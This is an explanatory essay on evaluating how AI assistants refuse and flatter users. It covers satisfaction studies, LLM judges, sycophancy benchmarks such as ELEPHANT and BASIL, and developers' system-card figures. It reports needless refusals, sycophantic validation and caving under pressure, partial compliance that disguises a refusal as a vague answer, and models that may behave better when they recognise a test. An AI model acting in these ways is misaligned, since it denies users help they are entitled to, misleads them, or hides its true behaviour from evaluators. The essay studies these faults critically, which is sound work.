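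People preferred full compliance whatever their motive. Motive explained almost none of the variation in their ratings, while how well the reply matched their expectations explained the most. Even their views on how ethically the chatbot had behaved depended strongly on the type of reply, after the researchers controlled for motive. Participants with a harmful motive also reacted worse to refusals than those with an innocent one, so ratings fell further when the refusal was right.

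These participants were playing a role, and nobody was at risk of being hurt. Zheng and colleagues had also screened every reply for harmful content, so the person looking for offensive material received ordinary jokes. The experiment shows that people dislike refusals of mild requests even when they know the motive is bad, but not that they would approve of an assistant that helped with a violent crime.

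### The refusal people liked best

Of the four kinds of refusal, partial compliance lowered satisfaction and the other favourable ratings the least, by less than half as much as direct refusal. Explanations and redirections fell in between. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to withhold risky details without driving users away.

These ratings call for caution because the paper defines a partially compliant reply as one that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and acknowledges that this creates "an illusion of compliance". Among other favourable ratings, participants rated these replies, which hide a refusal, as more transparent than replies that simply said no.

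Suppose a user is about to scrub a small bathroom and asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. An overcautious developer has trained the assistant not to name mixtures that give off toxic gas. If the assistant partially complied, it would tell her that cleaning products contain many chemicals, that ventilation is important and that labels are worth reading. All of this is true and sounds like a full answer, so she might pour bleach over an acidic descaler. If the assistant refused openly, it would say that it can't list dangerous mixtures, advise her to use only one product at a time and suggest where to check. She would probably like this reply less, but she would know that something was missing.

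OpenAI's "safe completions" are a third option. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that they aim to meet the user's underlying need without giving harmful details. In the bathroom example, the assistant could warn the user never to mix bleach with acids or ammonia, and leave out anything that would help someone produce the gas on purpose. She gets what she needs, so the omission does her no harm. If an assistant leaves out something the user does need, it should tell her so, or its safe completion becomes partial compliance. Hiding that an answer is deliberately incomplete would often count as lying under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec.

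Participants may have liked partial compliance only because general information is useful, so the ratings don't prove that people like being misled. The closest comparison is with redirection, in which the chatbot also offers information but admits that it is declining. Redirection got worse ratings, which suggests that admitting a refusal lowers ratings. However, the information it offered was often on a safer, related topic, so it may have been rated lower because it was less useful.

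Users also rate refusals poorly when an assistant doesn't know the answer. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised their satisfaction score from 1.23 to 1.91. Average satisfaction across all replies was still slightly lower than with an assistant that never refused, so a developer who chose by satisfaction would pick the assistant that made up answers.

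Current training doesn't necessarily favour partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues had five public preference models and GPT-4o score the five replies, and these judges often scored partial compliance lowest of the refusals. The team also tested nine assistants, which seldom used it. The paper advises bringing preference models closer to users' ratings, but a developer who did this could reward vagueness unless the raters could see what the assistant had left out.

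### Fifty thousand votes

The participants in that experiment had made-up motives, whereas people on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 of these votes. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, then trained a classifier to recognise refusals and distinguish ethical ones, where the model declines because the request is harmful or inappropriate, from technical ones, where it lacks the ability or information to answer, for example when a user asks for the current price of gold.

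Ordinary answers won 36% of their votes, lost 33%, and tied in the rest. Technical refusals won 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time.

Both kinds of refusal leave the user without an answer, so something else must explain the difference in how users rate them. Pasch suggests that users accept a technical limit as a fact but hear an ethical refusal as a judgment on themselves. But the requests also differed. When one model refuses on ethical grounds, the other can often answer in full, but no model without access to live data can give the current price of gold.

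Users were a little more forgiving of refusals when the request was risky. Ethical refusals won 11% of votes on requests that OpenAI's automated moderation tool flagged as unsafe, compared with 7% on the others. Since 11% is far below 36%, needless refusals probably account for only a small part of the penalty. The tool misses some unsafe requests and flags some safe ones, so the true difference between justified and needless refusals could be larger.

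Longer ethical refusals also won more often, with a win rate nine percentage points higher for each standard deviation of added length. Longer refusals often contain reasons or alternatives, but Pasch measured only their length and their similarity to the prompt, so the votes don't show whether users valued the reasons or the alternatives. Users were much more tolerant of a warning followed by an attempt at an answer than of a refusal. These responses won 27% of the time against an ordinary answer.

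### LLM judges are kinder to refusals

Developers often replace human votes with an LLM judge, which is faster and cheaper. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of answers. Ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% with users. Part of the difference is that the LLM judges declared far fewer ties. The following table excludes ties and shows the share of the remaining comparisons that each kind of answer won.

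| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges rated technical refusals much as users did but rated ethical ones far more favourably. Pasch thinks safety training may have caused this, though the study didn't test it. The study also didn't compare the judges' verdicts on harmful and harmless requests, so they may have favoured only good refusals or all of them. A developer who replaces users' votes with a judge's verdicts may therefore end up with an assistant that refuses too much instead of too little.

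### Leaving or trying again

Votes record which answer people prefer, but not what they do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing conversation logs to measure what people do next. The method relies on the randomness in how models choose their words, which can lead the same model to refuse a request one day and answer it the next. Simply comparing refused requests with answered ones would mislead, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner even when the model answers them.

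1. Take the conversations that one model had with its users, and keep those whose opening request carries some risk, according to an automated moderation tool.
2. Have a language model label each first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Find requests that are nearly identical, some of which the model refused and some of which it answered.
4. Compare how often the two groups of users sent another message.

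In one pair, two users sent the model Vicuna-13b identical requests for a violent gangster's speech. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who continued. The main estimates also use conversations without a close match. For these, a statistical model uses the request's wording and risk score to estimate how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue.

With the model Koala-13b, users who met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than the others. After adjustment for the kinds of requests and users involved, the difference was only 3 points and no longer statistically significant.

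Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations and obtained 13 estimates precise enough to interpret. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and conversations | Change in the share of users who continued, in percentage points | Clear effect? |
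|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, general conversations | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, mostly risky requests | −2.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 | No |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, mostly risky requests | +8.2 | No |

The two GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model on the same website, so how much a refusal lowers a user's rating depends on who is asking as well as on the model. All the models are now old, and the way assistants refuse has changed. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 but in at most 4% by early 2026. Most of the users were enthusiasts and testers. A hidden difference between the matched requests, such as a trick phrase meant to get round the safeguards, could also distort the results.

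The GPT-3.5-turbo result shows why continued conversation is a poor sign of satisfaction or safety. After a refusal, 41% of follow-up messages were blank. A blank message made the model try again, and it often then produced what it had just refused. Of the follow-ups that contained text, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further. A developer who counted messages would have recorded all this as engagement. If someone asks for help with a threat and gives up after a refusal, the count falls, even though the refusal may have done what it should. Kireyev warns against optimising for engagement alone and asks developers to weigh any loss of users against the harm that refusals prevent.

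### When the low rating is fair

Many refusals deserve their bad ratings. The moderation tool flagged only 30% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds in the Arena data. The other 70% often involved things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. Some may have been harmful in ways the tool couldn't detect, but it seems unlikely that most were.

Over-refusal remains a problem in newer models. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, note that safety training often makes models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Training them to reason about a request before answering helps only partly, because the reasoning often confirms a decision the model would have made anyway.

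Needless refusals can also be dangerous. A user cleaning her bathroom is at greater risk if the assistant won't tell her which cleaning products not to mix. If she learns that it refuses ordinary questions, she may stop asking it about safety or switch to an assistant with fewer safeguards.

Sometimes a model is right to refuse but words the refusal badly. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the harm or illegality of the request, while only 6% referred to the model's own rules. None of the models softened a refusal with hedging, but 39% of the refusals included some safer, substantive help, and 55% offered to help with something else. The researchers didn't ask users how they felt about the refusals, but a user who asks about crime for a novel has good reason to resent a reply that treats her as a suspect.

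### Refusals to people in distress

The moral tone is most troubling in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The models in Li and colleagues' study were more sympathetic on these subjects than on others, but about 40% of their refusals still called the request or the intention behind it wrong. People who are suicidal or self-harming often already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

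In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One man was chatting with an assistant about how alcohol made him more tired as he got older when it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side and wondered what would happen to the things he had told it. His discomfort reflected a real fault in the reply, because the assistant had mistaken an ordinary conversation for a medical question.

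Standard crisis messages can fail people too. In the United States, they typically refer people to 988, a suicide and crisis line. One woman in the study avoided it because she feared for her privacy and knew that calls can lead to police visits. She also has a disability and found suggestions such as a walk outside insensitive. A professional warned that someone who already feels hopeless may take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abruptly ending a supportive conversation can leave a severely distressed user isolated and so increase the danger the refusal was meant to reduce.

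People who receive crisis messages may have turned to a chatbot because they didn't want to call anyone. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis (*Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 2025). About a third said they had feared being judged by other people, and about a third had no friend or professional available at the time. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. Helplines reduce immediate risk for people who call, so a helpline number is worth giving, but for many users it isn't enough.

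The chatbot's help satisfied 79% of these 53 people, but this doesn't establish that it was safe. The respondents had volunteered through a mental health organisation's website and newsletter, and each described only the occasion they remembered best. People whose conversations ended in disaster couldn't answer the survey. The 16 mental health experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed considered contact with other people essential in a crisis. The team concludes that a chatbot should calm the immediate danger and prepare the user to take a helpful step, such as talking to someone. A comforting conversation that makes human help seem unnecessary could do neither and still earn an excellent rating.

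Users can also come to approve of a refusal that first upset them. Another man in the study by Tang and colleagues was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing his problems and told him to seek help, and he felt he was losing a friend. He later thought ChatGPT had done the right thing and wished he had listened earlier. He also called himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The same referral might have been useless to someone with no care nearby.

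In the survey, participants rated the effects of refusals described in short scenarios, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. On average, they rated the short-term effects at 3.49 and the long-term effects at 4.07, close to neutral. The ratings are guesses about other people's experiences, and the scenarios came mainly from complaints in the news and on Reddit. The ratings fit the man's change of mind, but they don't show how often such changes happen.

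Both users and professionals wanted assistants to ask what a person means before refusing. One professional said clinicians ask about plans, intentions and access to means, and respond more strongly as the danger rises. Users also wanted the assistant to stay in the conversation and not blame them. For example, it could decline to discuss methods of self-harm but still ask whether the person is safe and help them decide whom to contact.

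Gentle wording can again make a refusal less candid. One woman liked that the companion app Replika declines a topic by saying it is still learning to talk about it. If the real reason is a safety rule, that wording is kinder than a flat refusal but untrue. Yet she preferred open refusals to an assistant quietly changing the subject. To an experienced user, she said, a quiet change of subject is "camouflaged" and "pollutes the voice" she had come to rely on. Partial compliance, which rated so well in single exchanges, may therefore lose its appeal once users learn to recognise it.

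### What a lost vote tells an evaluator

From a drop in satisfaction after a refusal, an evaluator can infer that people didn't get what they wanted, but very little about whether they should have got it. In Pasch's data, the moderation tool had flagged 30% of the requests that met an ethical refusal. It had flagged about 25% of those where the refusal lost its vote and about 40% of those where it won. Learning that a refusal lost should therefore lower an evaluator's estimate of the probability that the request was risky by only roughly five percentage points.

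Evaluators have to look at the requests themselves to separate justified refusals from needless ones, for instance with paired tests that set harmful requests beside similar harmless ones. Ratings are more useful after that. If two versions of an assistant refuse the same harmful requests and are equally open about it, the one with the better ratings probably explains itself better or treats people more kindly. But if one version conceals its refusals, the comparison favors it for doing so.

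When a person is in distress, even a careful reading of the conversation may not show whether a referral was useful, because that depends on what the person does next. The man who lived near the crisis centre would probably have given ChatGPT a thumbs-down on the day and a thumbs-up later. Someone who closed the chat and contacted nobody might have left no rating.

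## Ways to measure appropriate friction

A sound measure of friction needs cases where the facts or the stakes call for it, and matched cases where they don't. If a developer instead replaced satisfaction scores with a count of how often an assistant agrees with users, and aimed for less agreement, an assistant that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

### Two error rates

Suppose evaluators collect 100 cases of each kind. In one case, a business plan contains a multiplication error that hides a loss. In the matched case, the sum is right and the business really makes a profit. Three assistants answer all 200 cases, and the evaluators calculate

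balanced accuracy = (share of due cases with an objection + share of undue cases without one) ÷ 2

| Assistant | Objections in 100 due cases | Objections in 100 undue cases | Balanced accuracy | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| B | 80 | 15 | 82.5% | 75.6% |
| C | 95 | 60 | 67.5% | 64.4% |

An assistant that always objected would get a balanced accuracy of 50%, and so would one that never did.

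The satisfaction scores assume that users approve of 85% of answers without an objection, 70% of due objections and 40% of undue ones. Under these assumptions, A scores highest even though it misses 70 of the 100 problems, and an assistant that never objected would score even higher. B makes 50 more due objections than A and ten more undue ones. It would outscore A only if users approved of due objections more than nine percentage points more often than of answers without an objection to the same requests.

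Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of case equal weight, but in real use friction is probably warranted much less than half the time. If it is warranted in 100 of 1,000 conversations, A misses 70 problems and objects needlessly 45 times, while B misses 20 and objects needlessly 135 times. A therefore makes fewer mistakes in total. B is the better choice only if a missed problem does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a needless objection, and C beats B only if the ratio exceeds 27. B is clearly better than A for drug doses, but it may not be for comments on a haiku. Evaluators should therefore report both error rates for each topic and state how they weigh them. They also need more than 100 cases of each kind, because with that few the five-point gap between A and C could easily be due to chance.

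### ELEPHANT and the quarrel told from both sides

*ELEPHANT*, a set of tests for social sycophancy, uses human replies to judge how much support is appropriate. It contains advice requests and Reddit posts that also appear in the *Science* study, plus 3,777 statements that rest on an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". GPT-4o marks whether each reply validates the user, avoids clear guidance, or accepts the user's framing. For the advice requests and Reddit posts, the score is the model's rate of each behavior minus the human rate. On the advice requests, the 11 models tested in 2025 validated users 72% of the time (22% for people), avoided clear guidance 84% of the time (21% for people), and accepted the user's framing 88% of the time (60% for people).

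A score of zero means that a model does these things as often as people do, but it may do them in the wrong places. Validating users whom people challenged can offset challenging users whom people validated. The tests still exposed an overcorrection when the researchers told models to be less validating. The models stopped affirming anyone, even when appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" made them apply the instruction to nearly all prompts or almost none.

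*ELEPHANT* includes another test that relies less on the human baseline. It uses 1,591 quarrels in which Reddit users sided with the poster, along with GPT-4o's retelling of each from the other party's point of view. In one post, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a "much-needed night" out with her coworkers. The model being tested reads each version separately and may reply only that the narrator is or isn't in the wrong.

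| | Mother's version: not in the wrong | Mother's version: in the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Teenager's version: not in the wrong** | Sides with whoever asks; counts as sycophancy | Agrees with the community |
| **Teenager's version: in the wrong** | Consistent, but disagrees with the community | Blames whoever asks; doesn't count as sycophancy |

On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama model. A model that blamed every user would score a perfect 0%, and one that flipped a coin would score about 25%, so a low score is good only if most pairs fall in the top right cell. The retelling also changes the facts the model is given. The mother calls her evening much needed, which the teenager doesn't mention, so a fair reader might excuse each narrator without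 wanting to please either.

The latest results, from November 2026, are in Klem and Peters (2026), *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They ran parts of ELEPHANT on four newer models, through both the companies' consumer apps and the programming interface (API) that developers use. The rates below are pooled across the four kinds of sycophancy.

| Model | Through the API | In the consumer app |
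|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek cleared both narrators of blame in 82.3% of quarrels through the API but only 43.0% in its app, while ChatGPT did so 24 percentage points more often in its app. The study can't explain these differences because the apps add instructions and other features that outsiders can't see. The differences matter because most of the public uses the apps, while 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on APIs, according to a review that Klem and Peters cite.

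Klem and Peters also gave the apps each prompt three times. GPT-4o's three labels didn't all match for about a quarter of the combinations of model, prompt and type of sycophancy it graded, so one reply per prompt is unreliable for judging a particular case. The both-sides verdicts were more consistent, with 91% unanimous.

A low score on one kind of sycophancy doesn't guarantee a low score on another. SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users dispute facts, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT ranked a Gemini model the least sycophantic. As *FIGS* objected, ELEPHANT also treats some ordinary warmth as a fault, so a drop in its validation score may mean only that an assistant has become colder.

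### BASIL and justified changes of mind

A user who disagrees may have a good reason, and an assistant that changes its mind for that reason isn't caving in. To separate caving in from reasonable changes of mind, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probabilities, such as the chance that a negotiation will end in a deal or that people in a given country will find an action acceptable. Each question had three versions: one with no opinion, one saying that a named stranger believes the outcome will occur, and one in which the user says "I believe" it will.

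Anyone's opinion can be evidence, so a rational model may move somewhat towards the stranger's view. Atwell and colleagues count only the additional move when the same opinion comes from the user:

extra shift = log(p_user ÷ (1 − p_user)) − log(p_stranger ÷ (1 − p_stranger))

If a model gives a deal a 60% chance when Maria expects one and a 75% chance when the user does, the user's opinion has doubled the odds compared with Maria's, from 1.5 to 3. The extra shift in log odds is log 3 − log 1.5, or about 0.69.

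| Model | Shift towards a stranger's opinion | Extra shift towards the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift appeared even when a stranger rather than the user held the opinion. Without that comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole shift to sycophancy.

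BASIL also checks whether a model's final estimate fits its own earlier ones. The model first estimates the chance of an outcome X, then how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the estimate it should reach after seeing the evidence:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose the model thinks a deal has a 50% chance, and that a friendly message would arrive in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. After a friendly message, it should put the chance at 67%. If it answers 70% to a neutral question and 85% to a user who expects a deal, the user's opinion has moved it further from 67%. If it answers 50% and then 65%, the opinion has moved it closer, but for the wrong reason. In the experiments, deferring to the user mostly increased the error when a model was already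 overreacting to the evidence, and reduced it when the model was underreacting. A developer who tracked only this error could mistake deference for better reasoning.

A model can update its beliefs consistently and still be wrong if its starting beliefs were absurd. Users also know more than a stranger about their own lives, so some extra weight on their opinions may be justified. A model may also give a careful percentage in a test but agree warmly with the user in conversation. Comparing users with strangers is still useful because it can show when training has replaced one bias with another. To reduce the bias towards users, Atwell and colleagues trained the small Llama model on its own most consistent estimates. This cut the extra shift towards the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift towards strangers' opinions rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had largely stopped favouring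 the user but now deferred to strangers too.

### Pairs of harmful and harmless requests

Tests of refusals need matched cases too. For example, one user might ask which cleaning products she must never mix, and another might ask which mixture would drive a neighbour out of his flat. The assistant passes if it answers the first user and withholds the recipe from the second. An assistant that always refuses or always answers would fail the pair.

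Reporting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately reveals trade-offs that a single refusal rate would hide. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity test cases for its coding tool, but also refuses more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts over GPT-5.6 Sol, including in cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

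Test cases that separate harmful requests from harmless ones are hard to build. If every harmful request mentions a victim and no harmless one does, a model can pass by reacting to a few words. Evaluators can make the wording nearly identical and put the detail that separates the two requests several messages earlier. They also need more than two grades for the answers, because a test that only looks for the words of a refusal would count partial compliance, a vague reply that hides a refusal, as help. A grader should check whether a user with a harmless request got the information she needed and, if not, whether the assistant told her it was leaving something out.

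### Pressure and delusions over many turns

An assistant may resist a user's first attempt and give in at the fifth, so a single-turn test can miss the failure. In a 2026 study summarised by Klem and Peters, Kirgis and colleagues had a language model play users in 20-turn conversations across 14 scenarios, some of them high-risk. Another model graded every turn for nine behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or giving harmful advice. On a flattery scale with a maximum of 3, GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 averaged 0.77 and 0.78.

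The newer model clearly did better, but an average over turns can hide severe sycophancy late in a conversation. An assistant that shows no sycophancy for 15 turns and the maximum for the last five averages 0.75, the same as one that is mildly flattering in three turns out of four. The first assistant may be far more dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality, so evaluators should also record when an assistant first endorses the false belief and whether it later recovers.

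Tests of this kind also need users who are right. An assistant should gently doubt a user who believes without evidence that her neighbours are watching her, but not one who has found a camera pointed at her bedroom and reported it to the police. An assistant that doubted both would score very well if the test contained only delusions. The same goes for factual arguments. Naveed and Fain's objective assistant did well on the pressure test, but so would a stubborn assistant that started with the right answers. The stubborn assistant would lose points if half of the challenges were correct.

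### The figures in system cards

OpenAI's sycophancy figures for GPT-5 come from a fixed set of prompts and from real traffic. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores on the fixed prompts of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's standard version and 4 for its reasoning version. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* records that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early A/B tests. On the fixed prompts, the standard version's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, so the two sets of results roughly agree.

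Yet *ELEPHANT* found GPT-5 highly sycophantic. On the statements with unsupported assumptions, it accepted the user's framing more often than any other model tested. A model could improve a great deal on OpenAI's measure and still have this less obvious fault. Each company writes its own prompts and instructs its own grader, so such scores are useful for comparing a model with its predecessor, but not for comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's.

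Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, and also gives a result for the opposite fault, "wet blanket" responses. Reporting both makes it harder for a developer to pass off general gloominess as honesty. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In a September 2026 note on the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be read alongside its findings on whether the model knew it was being evaluated.

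### Personal guidance from Claude

Studying real conversations avoids the problem of artificial prompts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly.

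It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

The figure for spirituality is hard to interpret because few spiritual questions have an answer that a classifier can check, and respect for a user's faith may look much like a failure to speak frankly. Relationship questions are easier to assess, because nobody can know from one account that the absent partner is manipulative.

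Anthropic links the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pressure from users. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with 15% on average elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if the same 18% and 9% rates held in relationship conversations, sycophancy would appear in about 11% of them, not 25%. Most of the difference must come from one-sided stories or the nature of the questions.

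The company then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways users push back, and trained newer models on them. It tested each model by giving it the start of a real conversation in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, as if the model being tested had written those replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. In one example, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict under pressure, whereas Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described.

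This stress test used only conversations in which an earlier model had given in, so it measures missed objections but not needless ones. The conversations also came from people who had clicked the feedback button. Because much else changed between the two models, Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

### What counted as friction in 249,834 conversations

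*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) found friction in 49.7% of 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. But it defines friction as anything that slows or blocks the user's progress towards a goal, which covers much more than unwelcome answers.

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| The user's request was unclear and Claude misread it | 42.0% |
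| Claude alone, mostly through limited abilities or invented facts | 38.6% |
| The user alone, almost always through an unclear request | 19.4% |

Unclear requests played a part in about three-fifths of the conversations with friction. This does not mean that Claude challenges users half the time.

A classifier also judged whether the friction was productive, meaning it led to clarification, refinement or learning. In a third of topics, friction was both common and often productive. These topics, which included debugging software and developing a brand, contained 41% of the consequential or high-stakes tasks. The outcome was productive 81.5% of the time when users challenged Claude's reasoning and 76.8% of the time when they corrected a factual error.

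Productive friction isn't necessarily appropriate friction. If Claude invents a court case and the user catches it, the document may end up better, but the invention was still a fault. Conversely, a justified refusal may lead to no visible progress, especially if the user leaves. The labels are also lightly tested. For each one, the team compared the classifier with people on ten conversations. They agreed 56% of the time at first, and the team then reworded the classifier's instructions until it got all ten right. That is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other quarter of a million conversations.

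Designers sometimes build friction into the interface instead, with delays and locks. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a writing assistant that would draft text only after the writer had stated a position and an argument for it. Among 398 participants, this increased the time spent writing but not the total time, and writers used the assistant more than others who waited equally long without contributing anything. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six obstacles on 24 people, including one that hid the answer unless users held down four keys. All six made the work slower and more demanding, but also made people feel that the text was more their own. Such obstacles may encourage thought, but they slow down users who are right as much as those who are wrong, so they can't replace a well-judged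 objection.

### Feedback after the consequences

Transcripts end before most advice takes effect. Anthropic acknowledges it can't see how people acted on Claude's guidance, and suggests interviewing them afterwards. The interviews would have to cover more than satisfaction, since participants in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues rated the sycophantic assistant more highly throughout.

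Regret questions, such as "Knowing what happened, do you wish the assistant had answered differently?", can undervalue the friction that worked best. The coffee seller whose plan hid a monthly loss of £700 would probably say yes after three months of trading. But if she had heard about the error and dropped the plan, she would never see the £2,100 that the warning saved, and might remember only that the assistant discouraged her.

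Many people also won't reply, and users whom an assistant has harmed may be the least likely to. Randomly assigning users to two versions and comparing the results helps, because bad luck should affect both groups about equally, but the developer still has to check that similar people replied in each group.

Simulation can shorten the wait for real outcomes. In hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the probable consequences of an answer, and the rater reads them before judging it. The rater who first liked the praise for the coffee business would see three months of simulated losses before giving a score. The method can also show the loss that a warning prevented, which raters can't observe in real life. *ELEPHANT* cites work by Liang and colleagues (2025) on learning from such consequences as a promising alternative to training on immediate preferences.

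The simulator is the weak point. If it repeats the seller's multiplication error, it will report a false monthly profit of £1,300 and make the flattering answer look even better. A developer can give it the right figures for arithmetic, but nobody knows how a marriage will turn out. Simulated outcomes are most trustworthy when the consequences follow from known facts, and real follow-ups are more valuable when the consequences depend on how other people react.

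### Who decides, and how judges err

All of these measures need someone to judge when friction was appropriate. Anyone can check a multiplication and a pharmacist can check a dose, but no one has comparable authority over a quarrel, so labellers must rely on crowd opinion, company rules or the views of the people involved. The four tests for appropriate friction can guide their judgments, but people will still apply the tests differently.

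Evaluators can at least have two people label each case before either sees the assistant's reply, so that a charming answer can't influence them. If the labellers disagree, the case belongs in a separate contested group. In those cases, an assistant should probably admit the uncertainty, and penalising it for not taking a side would discourage it from doing so. Cases that affect a third person need labellers who consider that person's interests as well as the user's.

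Language models then do most of the grading, and their mistakes matter most when the fault is rare. If a judge catches a share s of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags a share f of good ones, then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge catches 85% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 5% of answers are actually sycophantic, the judge flags 9% of answers, and more than half of those are fine. If training halves the true rate to 2.5%, the judge still flags 7%, so the measured rate falls much less than the true rate.

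In *ELEPHANT*, GPT-4o matched the majority view of three human experts at least 83% of the time on each measure, so up to one label in six could be wrong. Random errors make it harder to tell models apart. Systematic errors, such as the judges' leniency towards ethical refusals in Pasch's study, are worse. A company that uses its own model both to train an assistant and to grade it may miss any fault that the model and the assistant share. Anthropic used Claude to grade the training answers on relationships and another Claude model to classify the real conversations, although its staff checked a small sample by hand.

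People should check a random sample of the answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because the flagged answers show only how often it raises false alarms, not what it misses. With estimates of s and f, evaluators can solve the formula for the true rate. They can also run a second judge from another developer and read the cases where the two disagree.

### What to read beside satisfaction at release

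A developer could report the following results alongside the satisfaction score before each release, for both the consumer app and the API.

| Measure | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Matched cases where friction is and isn't due, by topic | More missed problems or more needless objections |
| The same quarrel told from both sides | More pairs where the assistant clears both narrators, or blames both |
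| Paired harmful and harmless requests | More harmful help, more needless refusals or more hidden ones |
| Long conversations with true and false claims | Earlier surrender to false claims, or more doubt about true ones |
| Follow-up questions to a random sample of users | More regret than with the old version |

The developer should decide what would block a release before seeing the A/B test results. OpenAI has promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, and a limit set in advance makes such a promise harder to abandon once the ratings look good.

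Suppose an update raises satisfaction by two points. On matched health questions, the updated assistant misses 30 of 100 problems, up from 20, but objects needlessly to 10 of 100 questions with no problem, down from 15. If a tenth of health conversations contain a problem the assistant should raise, every 1,000 conversations will have ten more missed problems and 45 fewer needless objections. The update would be worth releasing only if a missed problem did less than 4.5 times as much harm as a needless objection. A missed dangerous drug combination does far more harm than that, so the developer should hold the update back or keep the old behaviour for health questions. The higher satisfaction score doesn't change this, because it may have risen as a result of the assistant leaving out needed warnings.

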